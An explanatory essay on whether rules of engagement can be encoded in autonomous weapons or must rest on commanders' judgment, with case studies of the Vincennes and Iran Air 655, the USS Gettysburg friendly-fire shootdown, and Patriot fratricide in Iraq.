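# Encoding Rules of Engagement in Autonomous Weapons or Relying on Commanders' Judgment

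## What rules of engagement are and what it means to encode them

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders from a competent authority that tell an armed force when, where, how and against whom it may use force. Armed forces wrote them for people, such as a pilot being approached by an unknown aircraft or a soldier at a checkpoint watching a car that has not slowed down. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. With such a weapon, a commander can either decide at the moment of attack whether the rules allow it, or decide beforehand, in terms a machine can process, and leave the machine to apply that decision later.

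Deciding in advance when a weapon will fire is an old practice. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014) observe in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* that mines arguably already fit the definition of an autonomous weapon, because whoever lays one chooses beforehand what contact, pressure or other signal will set it off. Recent weapons automate far more of the decision. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut, Ukraine, in 2024, using software to select targets within an area that people had chosen.

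### Where the rules come from

The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), a guide for US military lawyers, lists policy, operational and legal purposes for ROE. The policy purpose is to convey a government's aims to commanders who may be out of contact with it. For instance, ROE may rule out certain targets or weapons over concerns about escalation or foreign opinion. The operational purpose is to set the limits of a mission, so a unit on a training exercise abroad may be allowed to fire only in self-defence. The legal purpose is to keep commanders within domestic and international law. Commanders are responsible for the ROE, though lawyers help draft them.

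This mixture distinguishes ROE from international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict. IHL comes from treaties and custom and applies to all sides whatever their aims. ROE apply to one force, usually for one mission, and governments generally classify them. In the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement*, Cole, Drew and colleagues (2009) offer an unclassified menu of model rules and note that some states treat ROE as binding commands and others as guidance.

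ROE can be stricter than IHL but never looser, because the law binds the authority that issues the rules. For example, Cole and colleagues write that a commander may forbid any attack with foreseeable civilian damage, forbid attacks likely to kill children or a stated number of people, or order troops to disable a target they could lawfully destroy. Each commander down the chain of command may likewise tighten the rules from above but not loosen them.

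Anyone turning rules of engagement into software has to decide early whether an action is allowed when no rule covers it. The US standing rules are permissive, so a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic that no higher authority has restricted or reserved for its own approval. Under the Sanremo model, by contrast, a commander who finds no rule on an action must assume it is not authorised, except in self-defence. Two weapons given the same list of rules would therefore behave differently under these two defaults.

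ROE also change, sometimes daily at the start of an operation. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* suggests printing each new version of the soldiers' pocket card on different-coloured stock and destroying the old ones. When the rules are encoded in weapons, somebody must likewise load each new version into every weapon before its next engagement.

### What the rules contain

Some provisions depend on what people do. In the US rules, a *hostile act* is an attack or other use of force against US forces or others they protect, and *hostile intent* is the threat of imminent force. "Imminent" does not have to mean immediate, and whoever judges whether a threat is imminent must weigh all the facts known at the time. Other provisions depend on status. Once the proper authority declares a force hostile, US units may attack its members without waiting for them to do anything, unless they are surrendering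 or unable to fight because of wounds or sickness.

Air defence crews also work under a *weapons-control status*, which sets how freely they may fire. Under "weapons free" they may engage any aircraft they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight" they may engage only aircraft they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" they may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. A *no-strike list* names places and objects that nobody may attack. *Approval levels* reserve some decisions for senior people. In the US system, for example, only the President or the Secretary of Defense can authorise the defence of designated foreign nationals or foreign forces.

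Behind all of these stand three duties under IHL.

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, so the attacker has to know both who a person is and what they are doing.

Proportionality bans an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. It compares two forecasts, made before the attack, and does not depend on how the attack turned out. (Military lawyers also speak of proportionality in self-defence, which is a different idea: using no more force than the threat requires.)

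Precautions in attack are duties to verify targets, to choose means that limit civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful. These duties continue after the decision to attack. The last of the eleven steps in the Sanremo handbook's model targeting checklist permits the attack but requires the attacker to keep watching and to reassess if circumstances change.

### Rules, standards and what a sensor can measure

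Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 50, determines the result once someone establishes the facts it specifies. A standard, such as "drive carefully" or "excessive", leaves whoever applies it to weigh the circumstances. Despite their name, ROE contain both.

Many provisions in the Sanremo handbook already look almost like program code. They are sentences with blanks marked "SPECIFY", which the drafters fill with a distance, an area, a nationality or a weapon type. One prohibits coming within a given distance of a given area. Another requires crews to identify a target by a chosen number or combination of thirteen listed means, and a computer can count how many of these have given a positive result. The means include sight, thermal imaging, flight path and identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio query and reply by which an aircraft identifies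 itself as friendly.

| Provision | What it turns on | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Stay a stated distance from a stated area | Position | Measurable |
| Engage only during stated hours, or only tracks above a stated speed | Time, speed | Measurable |
| Attack only radars of a listed type | Frequency and pulse pattern of the emitter | Measurable |
| Do not attack anything on the no-strike list | A match between the target and an entry | Measurable, if the list is current |
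| Act only with a named commander's approval | Whether the approval exists | Measurable |
| Engage members of a declared hostile force | Membership | Mixed: equipment may give it away, but a person's role may not |
| Do not attack anyone who is surrendering | The meaning of a gesture or a movement | Evaluative |
| Respond to hostile intent | What someone is about to do | Evaluative |
| Do not cause excessive civilian harm | A comparison of harm and advantage | Evaluative |

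Calling a row measurable means only that people can agree beforehand on what would count as a correct answer, and then test whether the machine gets it. The information can still be unreliable, since a transponder can fail and a no-strike list can be months old.

Hostile intent shows why the evaluative rows are harder. Cole and colleagues list indicators such as aiming weapons, closing within weapon release range and illuminating a ship with radar. Sensors can detect several of these, but Cole and colleagues also write that there is "no checklist of indicators that will conclusively determine hostile intent". They ask forces to use their best judgment, based on intelligence, politics and everything else they know. A boat heading fast for a warship could produce the same measurements whether it was attacking or its crew had a dead radio and didn't know anyone was calling them.

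Soldiers can narrow that gap. At a well-built traffic checkpoint, they use signs, barriers, loudspeakers and laser pointers to slow an approaching car, and the driver's response to each gives them better evidence for their judgment. A machine could collect this evidence too, but somebody still has to decide what it means when a driver ignores a laser.

An evaluative provision can easily be worded like a measurable one. The *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) sets out ten sample ROE for a checkpoint where a language model directs the equipment. Two of them concern a perimeter and restricted zones, which a map can define. The first rule forbids lethal force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent. Sensors can measure speed and heading and may detect an object in a hand, but intent has to be inferred from such data, and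 the rule does not specify how. The tenth rule requires the system to keep to defensive monitoring when in doubt. This is a sensible choice about which error to prefer, but it works only if the model identifies the case as doubtful.

Policy can sometimes turn a standard into a rule. If a commander forbids any strike expected to kill more than a set number of civilians, a program can compare the estimated deaths with that limit. But the limit can only supplement the legal test of whether the expected civilian harm is "excessive". A strike expected to kill three civilians may fall within a limit of five and still be excessive if the target is one parked truck, so a force that applied only the limit would have ROE looser than the law. Whether any formula could replace the legal test is a separate and much-debated question.

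### Three places for human judgment

The first place is in writing the constraints, when commanders, lawyers and engineers decide before a mission what kinds of target a weapon may attack, where, for how long and under what conditions. Kelsey Atherton, writing in the trade publication C4ISRNET about a 2018 British working paper, describes this approach in systems that shoot down rockets and mortar shells. People set the parameters for these systems beforehand because the response has to be too quick for direct human control. Atherton calls the British model almost "human-in-the-code".

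A person can also approve each engagement, an arrangement known as "human in the loop". This places the decision closest to the facts of the attack, but that helps little if the person lacks time and information. A 2026 article by an Australian Army officer in The Cove, the army's professional discussion site, describes a hypothetical commander who has ninety seconds to authorise a strike recommended by a partner country's AI. The legal adviser has thirty of those seconds. The screen shows a confidence of 0.94, and the commander has met none of the people who spent sixteen hours studying the target. The article also cites reports that Israeli personnel approved recommendations from Lavender, an AI system, after about twenty seconds, though the Israeli military rejects those reports. In such cases a person formally makes the decision but may exercise very little judgment.

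In the third arrangement, called "human on the loop", the weapon selects and engages targets while an operator watches and can intervene. To stop a mistaken attack, the operator must notice that something is wrong and be confident enough to overrule the weapon before impact.

One weapon can combine all of these. Anderson and colleagues imagine a system that fires by itself but waits for higher authorisation when it estimates civilian damage above a certain level. A person sets that threshold and decides the cases above it, but the machine determines which cases those are. An estimate that is too low could keep a case from ever reaching the person.

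### Encoding as earlier judgment

Encoding ROE changes when people decide to use force, but they still make the decision. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) write in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* that because the environment partly triggers the weapon, people can decide to use force further in advance than with traditional arms. The people deciding rely on assumptions about future circumstances and may not know the exact target, place or time.

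Suppose that on Monday a staff programs an air defence weapon to engage anything that enters a closed zone above a certain speed without a valid IFF reply. Only enemy aircraft fit that description then. On Wednesday a relief agency starts flying into the zone, and its aircraft carry no military IFF. The weapon applies the rule correctly and shoots one down, which a person looking at Wednesday's flight schedule might have prevented. The human failure occurred either on Monday, when nobody provided for relief flights, or on Wednesday, when nobody updated the rule.

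Some proposals overlook this difference. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would turn ROE, targeting directives and the commander's intent into machine clauses that a legal officer reviews. For designated classes of engagement, the weapon could use force only after separate software locks, one for each designated officer, had all returned an "allow". This would protect against a single faulty or hacked component. The paper also presents the scheme as applying the commander's judgment to each engagement at the speed of the system. That is an overstatement, because the scheme applies a judgment about a class of situations, which is reliable only to the extent that the particular engagement fits the class.

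Human soldiers also act on decisions made in advance. According to the US handbook, good ROE give troops unambiguous guidance before they meet a threat. But the standing rules it reprints also remind commanders that ROE "can never substitute for their sound judgment". A soldier with a pocket card can use the earlier decision and still notice when it does not fit the situation.

### The main positions

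The case for encoded limits starts with how badly people can behave in battle. Anderson and colleagues argue that much of the law of war exists to contain soldiers' fear, anger and vengeance, which a machine does not have. A weapon that puts no crew at risk also reduces the pressure to answer a threat with heavy force. Speed can protect civilians too, because the less time passes between identifying a target and hitting it, the less likely someone is to have walked into the area. These are good arguments for encoding the measurable provisions, but weaker ones for encoding the rest. Anderson and colleagues acknowledged in 2014 that no existing weapon could assess civilian status or estimate harm as part of its own targeting. A mistaken rule also produces the same mistake in every weapon that carries it.

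The opposite view is that nobody can decide in advance whether a particular attack is lawful, because the answer depends on circumstances that do not exist yet. Better sensors would not fully answer this objection. Boulanin and colleagues trace the dispute to two readings of IHL. On the first, the law regulates effects, and a force may use any mix of people and machines as long as the anticipated and actual results are lawful. On the second, the law also requires human beings to make certain evaluations themselves. If tests show that machines make fewer unlawful attacks than people do, someone who holds the first reading should drop the objection, but the result would not settle the question for someone who holds the second. States' disagreement over this recurs throughout their treaty talks in Geneva.

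A third group would combine the two. In *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (Lieber Institute, 2024), Tobias Vestner of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy proposes using ROE as the framework for regulating military AI. ROE already combine law, policy and military aims, they can be specific to one system and one mission, and commanders can change them as events develop. Under his proposal, ROE could define the zone or the tasks for which operators may use a system. They could prescribe direct, shared or supervisory control for particular situations, set time checks, and require the system to flag unexpected events. They could also state when an operator must refer a decision to a superior or seek legal advice, and whether an algorithm that has developed new features needs a new legal review.

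The proposal's strength is that most of these rules would govern the people around the machine. It needs only an order specifying who must be asked when intent matters, not software that can recognise hostile intent. US policy already takes a similar approach. The directive on autonomy in weapons, as reproduced by the think tank CNAS (2023), requires those who authorise, direct or operate such weapons to follow the applicable ROE. Vestner does not explain how a system would detect that an event is unexpected, and referral upwards helps only when there is a working radio link and time to use it.

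Cherry and Johnson, in *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), are more confident that existing law and policy suffice. They compare an autonomous system to a platoon of Marines. Both have freedom in how they carry out a task, within limits set by others. For the platoon, these limits are the mission order, the law, the ROE and the commander's intent. The comparison is weaker for intent than for the other limits, because intent in US doctrine is a statement of purpose meant to guide subordinates when the operation does not go as planned. Marines can see that an order no longer serves its purpose and act on the purpose instead. A weapon that only checks position, speed and emitter type cannot do this and would keep applying the order.

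## Firing rules programmed in advance on Aegis warships

Naval commanders have been programming firing decisions into weapons in advance for about four decades. The best-documented example is Aegis, the combat system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers, which connects a long-range radar called SPY-1, computers and displays, and the ship's missiles. The Navy built it to survive mass attacks by Soviet anti-ship missiles, which might arrive faster than people could respond to each one. Much of its combat use has been in crowded waters, with airliners and friendly jets overhead. The crews of two Aegis cruisers, the *Vincennes* in 1988 and the *Gettysburg* in 2024, shot down aircraft that posed no threat. In both cases, people decided to fire, so the shootdowns are good evidence about commanders' judgment but only indirect evidence about programmed rules.

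### What a doctrine statement contains

A doctrine statement is a stored rule that pairs a condition with an action. The crew sets it before a fight, and Aegis then checks every track (an object the radar is following) against it. Other combat systems also use doctrine. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US military specification for technical manuals, describes crews inserting doctrine into a combat system by hand "to adjust and select automated system reactions".

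The most detailed public examples come from the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the official report on the *Vincennes*. It reproduces several of the statements the cruiser had loaded that day. Distances are in nautical miles, and censors removed some of the upper limits.

| Type | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
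| IFF | Any air or surface track more than 5 miles away | Query its transponder once a minute |
| Identification | An unidentified air track at least 30 miles away, at 55,000 feet or higher, flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots | Label it "assumed enemy" |
| Air alert | An inbound air track at 45 to 55 miles, or at 15 to 30 miles | Alert an operator |
| Surface alert | An inbound vessel at 15 to 25 miles that will pass within 4 miles, or at 5 to 15 miles that will pass within 2 | Alert an operator |

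These conditions test range, altitude, speed, heading, predicted closest approach and the track's current identity label, but not hostile intent. Everything they test is a measurement except the label, which can come from an IFF reply, an operator's opinion or another doctrine statement. One wrong label can therefore affect every statement that uses it.

Censors blacked out the first item on the list, so nobody outside the Navy can tell from the list whether the *Vincennes* had loaded a statement that fires missiles automatically. The investigators also found that no target tripped an alert statement during the engagement, which seems odd because the airliner flew inbound through the whole band from 30 to 15 miles. The finding is unexplained, but a hidden condition may account for it.

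### From manual to automatic fire

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who visited the Navy's Aegis training centre, describes four Aegis settings in his book *Army of None* (2018). In manual, people carry out each engagement. In semi-automatic, Aegis prepares the shot against tracks that match a statement, and a person decides whether to take it. Auto SM automates more of the preparation, but a person must still act before a missile leaves the ship. In Auto-Special, Aegis launches at matching tracks without further approval unless the crew stops it. The crew can block launches with a key-operated switch, break off a single engagement, or cease fire altogether.

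The captain of the *Vincennes*, Will Rogers, reserved the authority to release weapons to himself and his tactical action officer, who directed the ship in combat on his behalf. Presumably only those two could have put a self-firing statement into effect, though the investigators do not say so.

The data tapes from the *Vincennes* also show how a mostly manual engagement works. Before the ship could fire a missile, one operator had to request a radar to guide it, and another had to authorise the request and choose a weapon. The first operator pressed his request button more than twenty times, but Aegis blocked the request because the second had not finished the authorisation. The second operator kept pressing "engage" and "assign" while his console displayed a prompt to select a weapon. Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05 GMT, and the first missile left 17 seconds later. These locks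 enforced the order of the steps but did not test whether the target was hostile.

### One statement and two tracks

Suppose a captain expects sea-skimming missiles and approves a rule for automatic fire, invented here as an example. The ship fires two missiles at any air track that gives no valid friendly IFF reply, is within 20 miles, flies below 1,000 feet at more than 450 knots, and will pass within 3 miles of the ship. Two tracks then appear.

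| Test | Anti-ship missile | Friendly fighter with a dead transponder |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly IFF reply | None | None |
| Range | 15 miles | 15 miles |
| Altitude | 50 feet | 800 feet |
| Speed | 560 knots | 480 knots |
| Closest approach | 0 miles | 2 miles |
| Result | Aegis fires | Aegis fires |

The statement works well against the missile, which is about 96 seconds from the ship. An automatic launch leaves time for another attempt if the first one misses. A crew that had to notice the track, discuss it and press the necessary buttons might have time for only one attempt.

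The damaged fighter is returning from a raid, and its pilot is flying low and fast towards a carrier on the far side of the cruiser. As with the relief flights into the closed zone, the weapon has applied its rule correctly, but the rule does not cover the facts that would have spared the aircraft, such as the flight plan, a radio call, or someone remembering that four jets took off and only three have landed.

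The captain can adjust the numbers, but each adjustment creates another risk. Raising the minimum speed to 500 knots would spare this fighter, but also any missile flying at 490. Exempting a corridor for returning aircraft would help, but an enemy missile could fly down it or a damaged jet could miss it. The statement already excludes slow attack drones, which fly at perhaps 100 knots, and a second statement written to catch them would also catch helicopters. The risk depends on where the ship is. Far from land, with no friendly aircraft in the air, the original statement might be quite safe.

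### Phalanx and the time available in the Red Sea

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that shoots at missiles that get past the ship's other defenses, at a range of about a mile. A missile flying at 560 knots covers that last mile in a little over six seconds. No captain can weigh evidence in that time, so the human decision is whether to leave the gun in automatic mode. On the day of the *Vincennes* shootdown, one of the ship's two Phalanx mounts was broken, and the crew had the other in automatic anti-air mode with "hold fire" switched on.

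Phalanx uses simpler criteria than an Aegis statement, mainly how a target is moving, and its crew has less opportunity to adjust them to the day's conditions. Its short range makes up for much of this. The airliner over the Strait of Hormuz was eight miles away and above 13,000 feet when the missiles struck it, far beyond the gun's range. US policy exempts supervised weapons of this kind from its review rules when they defend crewed ships against sudden attack.

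Since late 2023, the Navy has faced its longest run of such attacks, in the Red Sea. By the end of 2024, the Houthi movement in Yemen had tried to engage Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times, according to a chart in the *Gettysburg* investigation that Air Force Times describes. Fortune (2024) and The Maritime Executive both report that crews had seconds to decide, though neither gives a measured interval. CNN reported that in January 2024 the destroyer *Gravely* used its Phalanx, the last layer of defense, to destroy a cruise missile about a mile from the ship.

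This supports programming some responses in advance, but it does not show that every Red Sea decision had to be made in seconds. Business Insider reported that in February 2024 a German warship fired on an American Reaper drone by mistake, and that the missiles missed only because the ship's radar malfunctioned. A Reaper is much slower than a cruise missile, so the crew's problem was probably knowing whose drone it was.

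### The *Vincennes* and Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes* was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. An Iran Air Airbus bound for Dubai took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran used for both civilian and military flights. It flew roughly towards the cruiser. Seven minutes later Rogers fired two missiles at what he believed was an F-14 fighter, and all 290 people on board the Airbus died.

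Afterwards the Navy flew the ship's data tapes to a laboratory in Virginia. The tapes showed an aircraft climbing steadily, from 900 feet near the runway to 7,000 feet at 29 miles and 13,500 feet at impact, at about 380 knots. Its transponder sent the same Mode III code, 6760, throughout. Civilian and military aircraft both use Mode III, but the Airbus had no equipment for Mode II, which is military.

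But Rogers's crew told him that the aircraft was an F-14, had replied in Mode II with a code the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s, and was descending towards the ship and gaining speed. The ship's own report that evening described the aircraft as descending at 7,800 feet, with a speed of 445 knots.

The investigators thought the Mode II reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, though they did not treat this as proven. An operator had selected the Airbus as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the plane, but the distance at which his equipment listened for replies stayed fixed on Bandar Abbas until he moved it by hand. An atmospheric layer was carrying radar and radio signals unusually far that day, so a military aircraft there could have answered, and he would have taken its reply for the Airbus's.

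The investigators found no such explanation for the reported descent. The reports came mainly from one petty officer, the tactical information coordinator, who called out range and altitude whenever the internal circuit was free and was shouting by the end. His own console would have shown the altitude rising. The officer advising Rogers on air defence passed the reports on without looking at the console in front of him. "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people," he told the investigators, meaning people he had worked with and trusted.

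Others in the same room were reading the correct altitudes aloud. The recorded radio warnings to the aircraft put it at 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. One officer stood up and called out that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. On the frigate *Sides*, 18 miles away, crewmen watched the plane climb, and at least one thought it was a regular airliner. The captain of the *Sides* decided it was no threat to his ship, partly because its course would not bring it close.

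#### The "scenario fulfillment" explanation

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist how so many people could have misreported what was on their screens. Drawing on their advice, he concluded that the coordinator, once convinced he was tracking an F-14, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit an attack. The report called this "scenario fulfillment". The crew had several reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of one around the Fourth of July, F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas, and an Iraqi aircraft had hit the US frigate *Stark* the year before. US ships in the area had issued 150 challenges in the previous month, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners.

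The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than its fame suggests. The two specialists arrived after the formal hearing had closed. The internal circuit that carried the altitude reports is not on the investigators' list of voice circuits the ship was recording, so the wording and timing of those reports are known only from memory. Some of those memories are demonstrably wrong. One supervisor recalled 7,800 feet at six miles, which matches the Airbus 33 seconds after the missiles hit, when it was falling. Fogarty also raises the more mundane possibility that the coordinator called out ranges and his listeners took them for altitudes, or that he misread one number as the other. The tapes establish that the plane climbed, but any explanation of why people believed otherwise is an inference.

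#### What the rules of engagement required

The Gulf ROE required a crew to identify an aircraft positively before declaring it hostile and engaging it, unless the aircraft committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. Rogers had no friendly fighter close enough to identify the contact by sight, and he judged that it was showing hostile intent.

Under supplementary orders, a captain whose radio call went unanswered could lock on to the contact with fire-control radar, turn the ship to give its weapons a clear line of fire, shoot flares, flash lights, train guns or fire warning shots. If the contact kept closing and the captain judged an attack imminent, he had a duty to defend the ship. The orders stated, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack."

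A programmer could encode most of that ladder. Its weakness is that silence counts as evidence of intent, which makes sense only if the target can perceive the warnings. Airliners normally carry nothing that detects a radar lock. The Navy's standard radio warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were addressing, and the investigators thought it impossible to know whether a pilot had heard a challenge unless he answered or turned. The orders also described the most serious threat as a suicide attack by a craft that behaved normally until the last moment, so even a textbook airliner climb would not clear an aircraft of suspicion.

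Fogarty found that Rogers had applied the ROE correctly to the information his crew gave him.

#### Criticisms of the official account

The Pentagon's first public account was wrong on basic facts. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had described a plane diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasted this with Fogarty's findings that the plane was slower, climbing and inside the corridor. Crowe's speed matches the 445 knots (about 512 miles an hour) that the *Vincennes* had reported, so the crew's mistake probably went up the chain of command unchecked. Spin is also possible. John Buche, a US diplomat who worked on the aftermath, recalled the government being in "full damage-control mode" in an account published by ADST, an oral-history archive.

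The official judgement on blame also drew objections. Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct by any US personnel, and Crowe placed the principal responsibility on Iran for starting the surface fight and letting an airliner fly into it. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that the Pentagon faulted one officer for not verifying the information he passed to the captain. But the covering memorandum in another copy of the report, the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), withdraws an administrative censure of an officer whose name is redacted.

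According to the Wikipedia article *Iran Air Flight 655*, the Iranian government maintains that the United States fired recklessly after provoking Iranian forces, and some analysts blame Rogers for being too aggressive. These critics can point to the official finding that the *Vincennes* entered Iranian territorial waters during the gunfight. The ROE allowed this only in pursuit of a force that still posed an imminent threat, and Fogarty accepted that this condition was met. If the critics are right, the most important decision was to close with the gunboats, and no firing rule for aircraft would have affected it.

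A June 1992 thesis, whose abstract The Black Vault reproduces, looks beyond stress to the ship's organisation for an explanation. The report also supports this. Rogers had moved his most trusted air-defence officer to a new position and left a less experienced one as anti-air warfare coordinator. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought this had removed a double check on the reports. The large screens Rogers watched could not display altitude in real time.

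#### Whether a stored rule would have fired

Aegis measured the aircraft's altitude correctly, and Fogarty wrote that Rogers "might not have engaged" had he relied only on the data in his combat system. But whether Aegis itself would have held fire depends on the firing rule programmed into it.

The identification statement loaded that day would not have labelled the Airbus an enemy, because the plane was flying at a quarter of the altitude and a third of the speed the statement required. The invented statement against sea-skimming missiles would not have matched the plane either. A rule that required a correlated Mode II reply, or an actual descent, would also not have triggered a launch.

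Rogers's own plan would have produced a different result if it had been programmed into Aegis. At about 06:51 he told his superiors that he would engage at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The task force also had a standing instruction to label every track originating in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Together these could easily be written as a doctrine statement to fire on any track that has that label, has received a warning, is still closing and comes within 20 miles. The correct data met all of these conditions. Aegis would have fired more than a minute before Rogers did, because he let the aircraft pass the 20-mile mark when his crew could detect no radar emissions from it. His judgement gave the airliner a chance that his rule would not have, but he used the extra time badly.

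Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Crist thought that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive, and argued that without the F-14 label Rogers would still have had an unidentified, closing and silent contact that he was obliged to treat as hostile. If Crowe is right, accurate data would not have saved Flight 655 under that policy, whether a person or a machine applied it. Crist ordered a correction to the instruction about tracks from Iran.

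### The *Gettysburg* and the friendly F/A-18s

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the carrier *Harry S. Truman* was recovering aircraft in the Red Sea after strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen. The Houthis had retaliated sooner than the crews expected. According to a US official cited in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*, the strike group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones. Then the cruiser *Gettysburg*, responsible for the group's air defence, fired two missiles within about a minute at two F/A-18 Super Hornets that were coming in to land.

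The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. The first jet's two aviators ejected just before a missile destroyed it. The second jet's crew accelerated, and the missile fired at them passed one or two plane lengths behind. The *Gettysburg* also targeted a third friendly jet but did not fire at it.

#### Failing identification systems

The crew of the *Vincennes* misreported what working sensors showed, but on the *Gettysburg* the sensors were faulty too. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes investigators on several IFF faults, including out-of-date returns, missing replies in the military's Mode 5 and replies that the system failed to match with shared tracks. Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had degraded over several weeks and failed for about three hours that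 evening. The crew had reduced the SPY-1 radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. A radar plane overhead also had problems. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) cites an account that the ship's identification systems broke down an average of eleven times a day.

The Washington Times (2025) reported that the watch had changed while the jets were returning and that the new operators were unaware of the IFF malfunction. Observers on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The two jets were labeled "unknown" because no friendly reply appeared on the screen. The *Gettysburg* had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes.

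#### The finding against the captain

The investigators still blamed the captain most. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes their conclusion that his decision to engage was "neither reasonable nor prudent". People at several levels could have prevented it. The captain had "low situational awareness", and his team could not help him regain it. According to The Washington Times, "multiple data points" showed that the aircraft were friendly.

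U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames too little joint training, poor cohesion across the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates speaking up when a superior is about to make a mistake. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) adds that the crew relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This looks like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. Accounts of the US Army's Patriot missiles in Iraq in 2003 also describe it.

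The Navy judged the two captains by different tests. Fogarty asked whether Rogers had acted prudently on the information his crew gave him, much of which was false. The *Gettysburg* investigators measured the captain's decision against the "totality of information available", including facts he had not taken in. Rogers might well have been judged more harshly by the second test, since consoles around him showed the aircraft's correct altitude.

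In the *Gettysburg* case, investigators found that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, Task & Purpose reported. They also thought the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot. A call of "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit had warned him, and word of a possible friendly-fire incident was spreading. But for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to break off, hold fire or cease fire, Air Force Times reported. The ship had fired both missiles within the first minute or so. An operator supervising an automatic weapon has the same task as those officers, and would have had to do it several times faster.

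#### What a stored rule would have done

Any answer here is more speculative than for the *Vincennes*, because press accounts of the investigation do not report the speed and altitude that Aegis had for the jets or which doctrine statements were active. But they describe the decision to fire as the captain's, and nothing in them suggests an automatic launch.

The jets' speed is the best reason to think that a stored rule might not have fired on them. A Super Hornet on final approach to a carrier flies at roughly 140 knots, far slower than an anti-ship cruise missile. If the radar showed the jets at about that speed, a statement with a 450-knot threshold would have excluded them. But the Houthis were also sending slow propeller-driven drones, and a captain who wanted automatic protection against those would have needed a threshold low enough to include a landing jet. Such a statement, testing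 for an unknown track that was inbound and close, would probably have fired on both aircraft. It would also have fired on the third jet if that one had matched, whereas the crew held back.

A safeguard that suspends automatic fire whenever IFF is unreliable would have required Aegis to detect that replies were missing because of its own fault and not because the aircraft had sent none. Some of the faults were in the Aegis software. Navy officials told The War Zone that the IFF problem existed across the fleet, and that the service had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting deficiencies in Aegis. Until those fixes arrived, someone who knew about the fault would have had to switch off the automatic-fire statement, and the watch on duty on the *Gettysburg* did not know about it.

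## Patriot friendly fire in Iraq in 2003

Fifteen years after the *Vincennes* shootdown, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army crews made the opposite mistake by trusting equipment that was wrong. They operated Patriot, a ground-based air and missile defence system that the Army has used since the 1980s. Within two weeks, Patriot missiles destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado, killing both crew, and a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. In a third incident, a US F-16 fired on a Patriot battery.

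Patriot crews had no orders to shoot at aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, notes that Patriot had no air defence role in that war. Its job was to stop ballistic missiles, though it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. A rule limiting a weapon to certain kinds of target protects a pilot only if the software classifies his aircraft as an aircraft, even though the rule itself may look easy for software to apply.

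### What the software decides and what the crew decides

A Patriot battery has one radar, up to eight launchers and an engagement control station, a cabin on a truck. During an air battle only the cabin is staffed, by two people who watch tracks on consoles and a third who runs the radios. Up to six batteries report to a battalion command post, which has a similar cabin. The Department of the Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a manual for these units, calls Patriot the first fully automated US air defence weapon.

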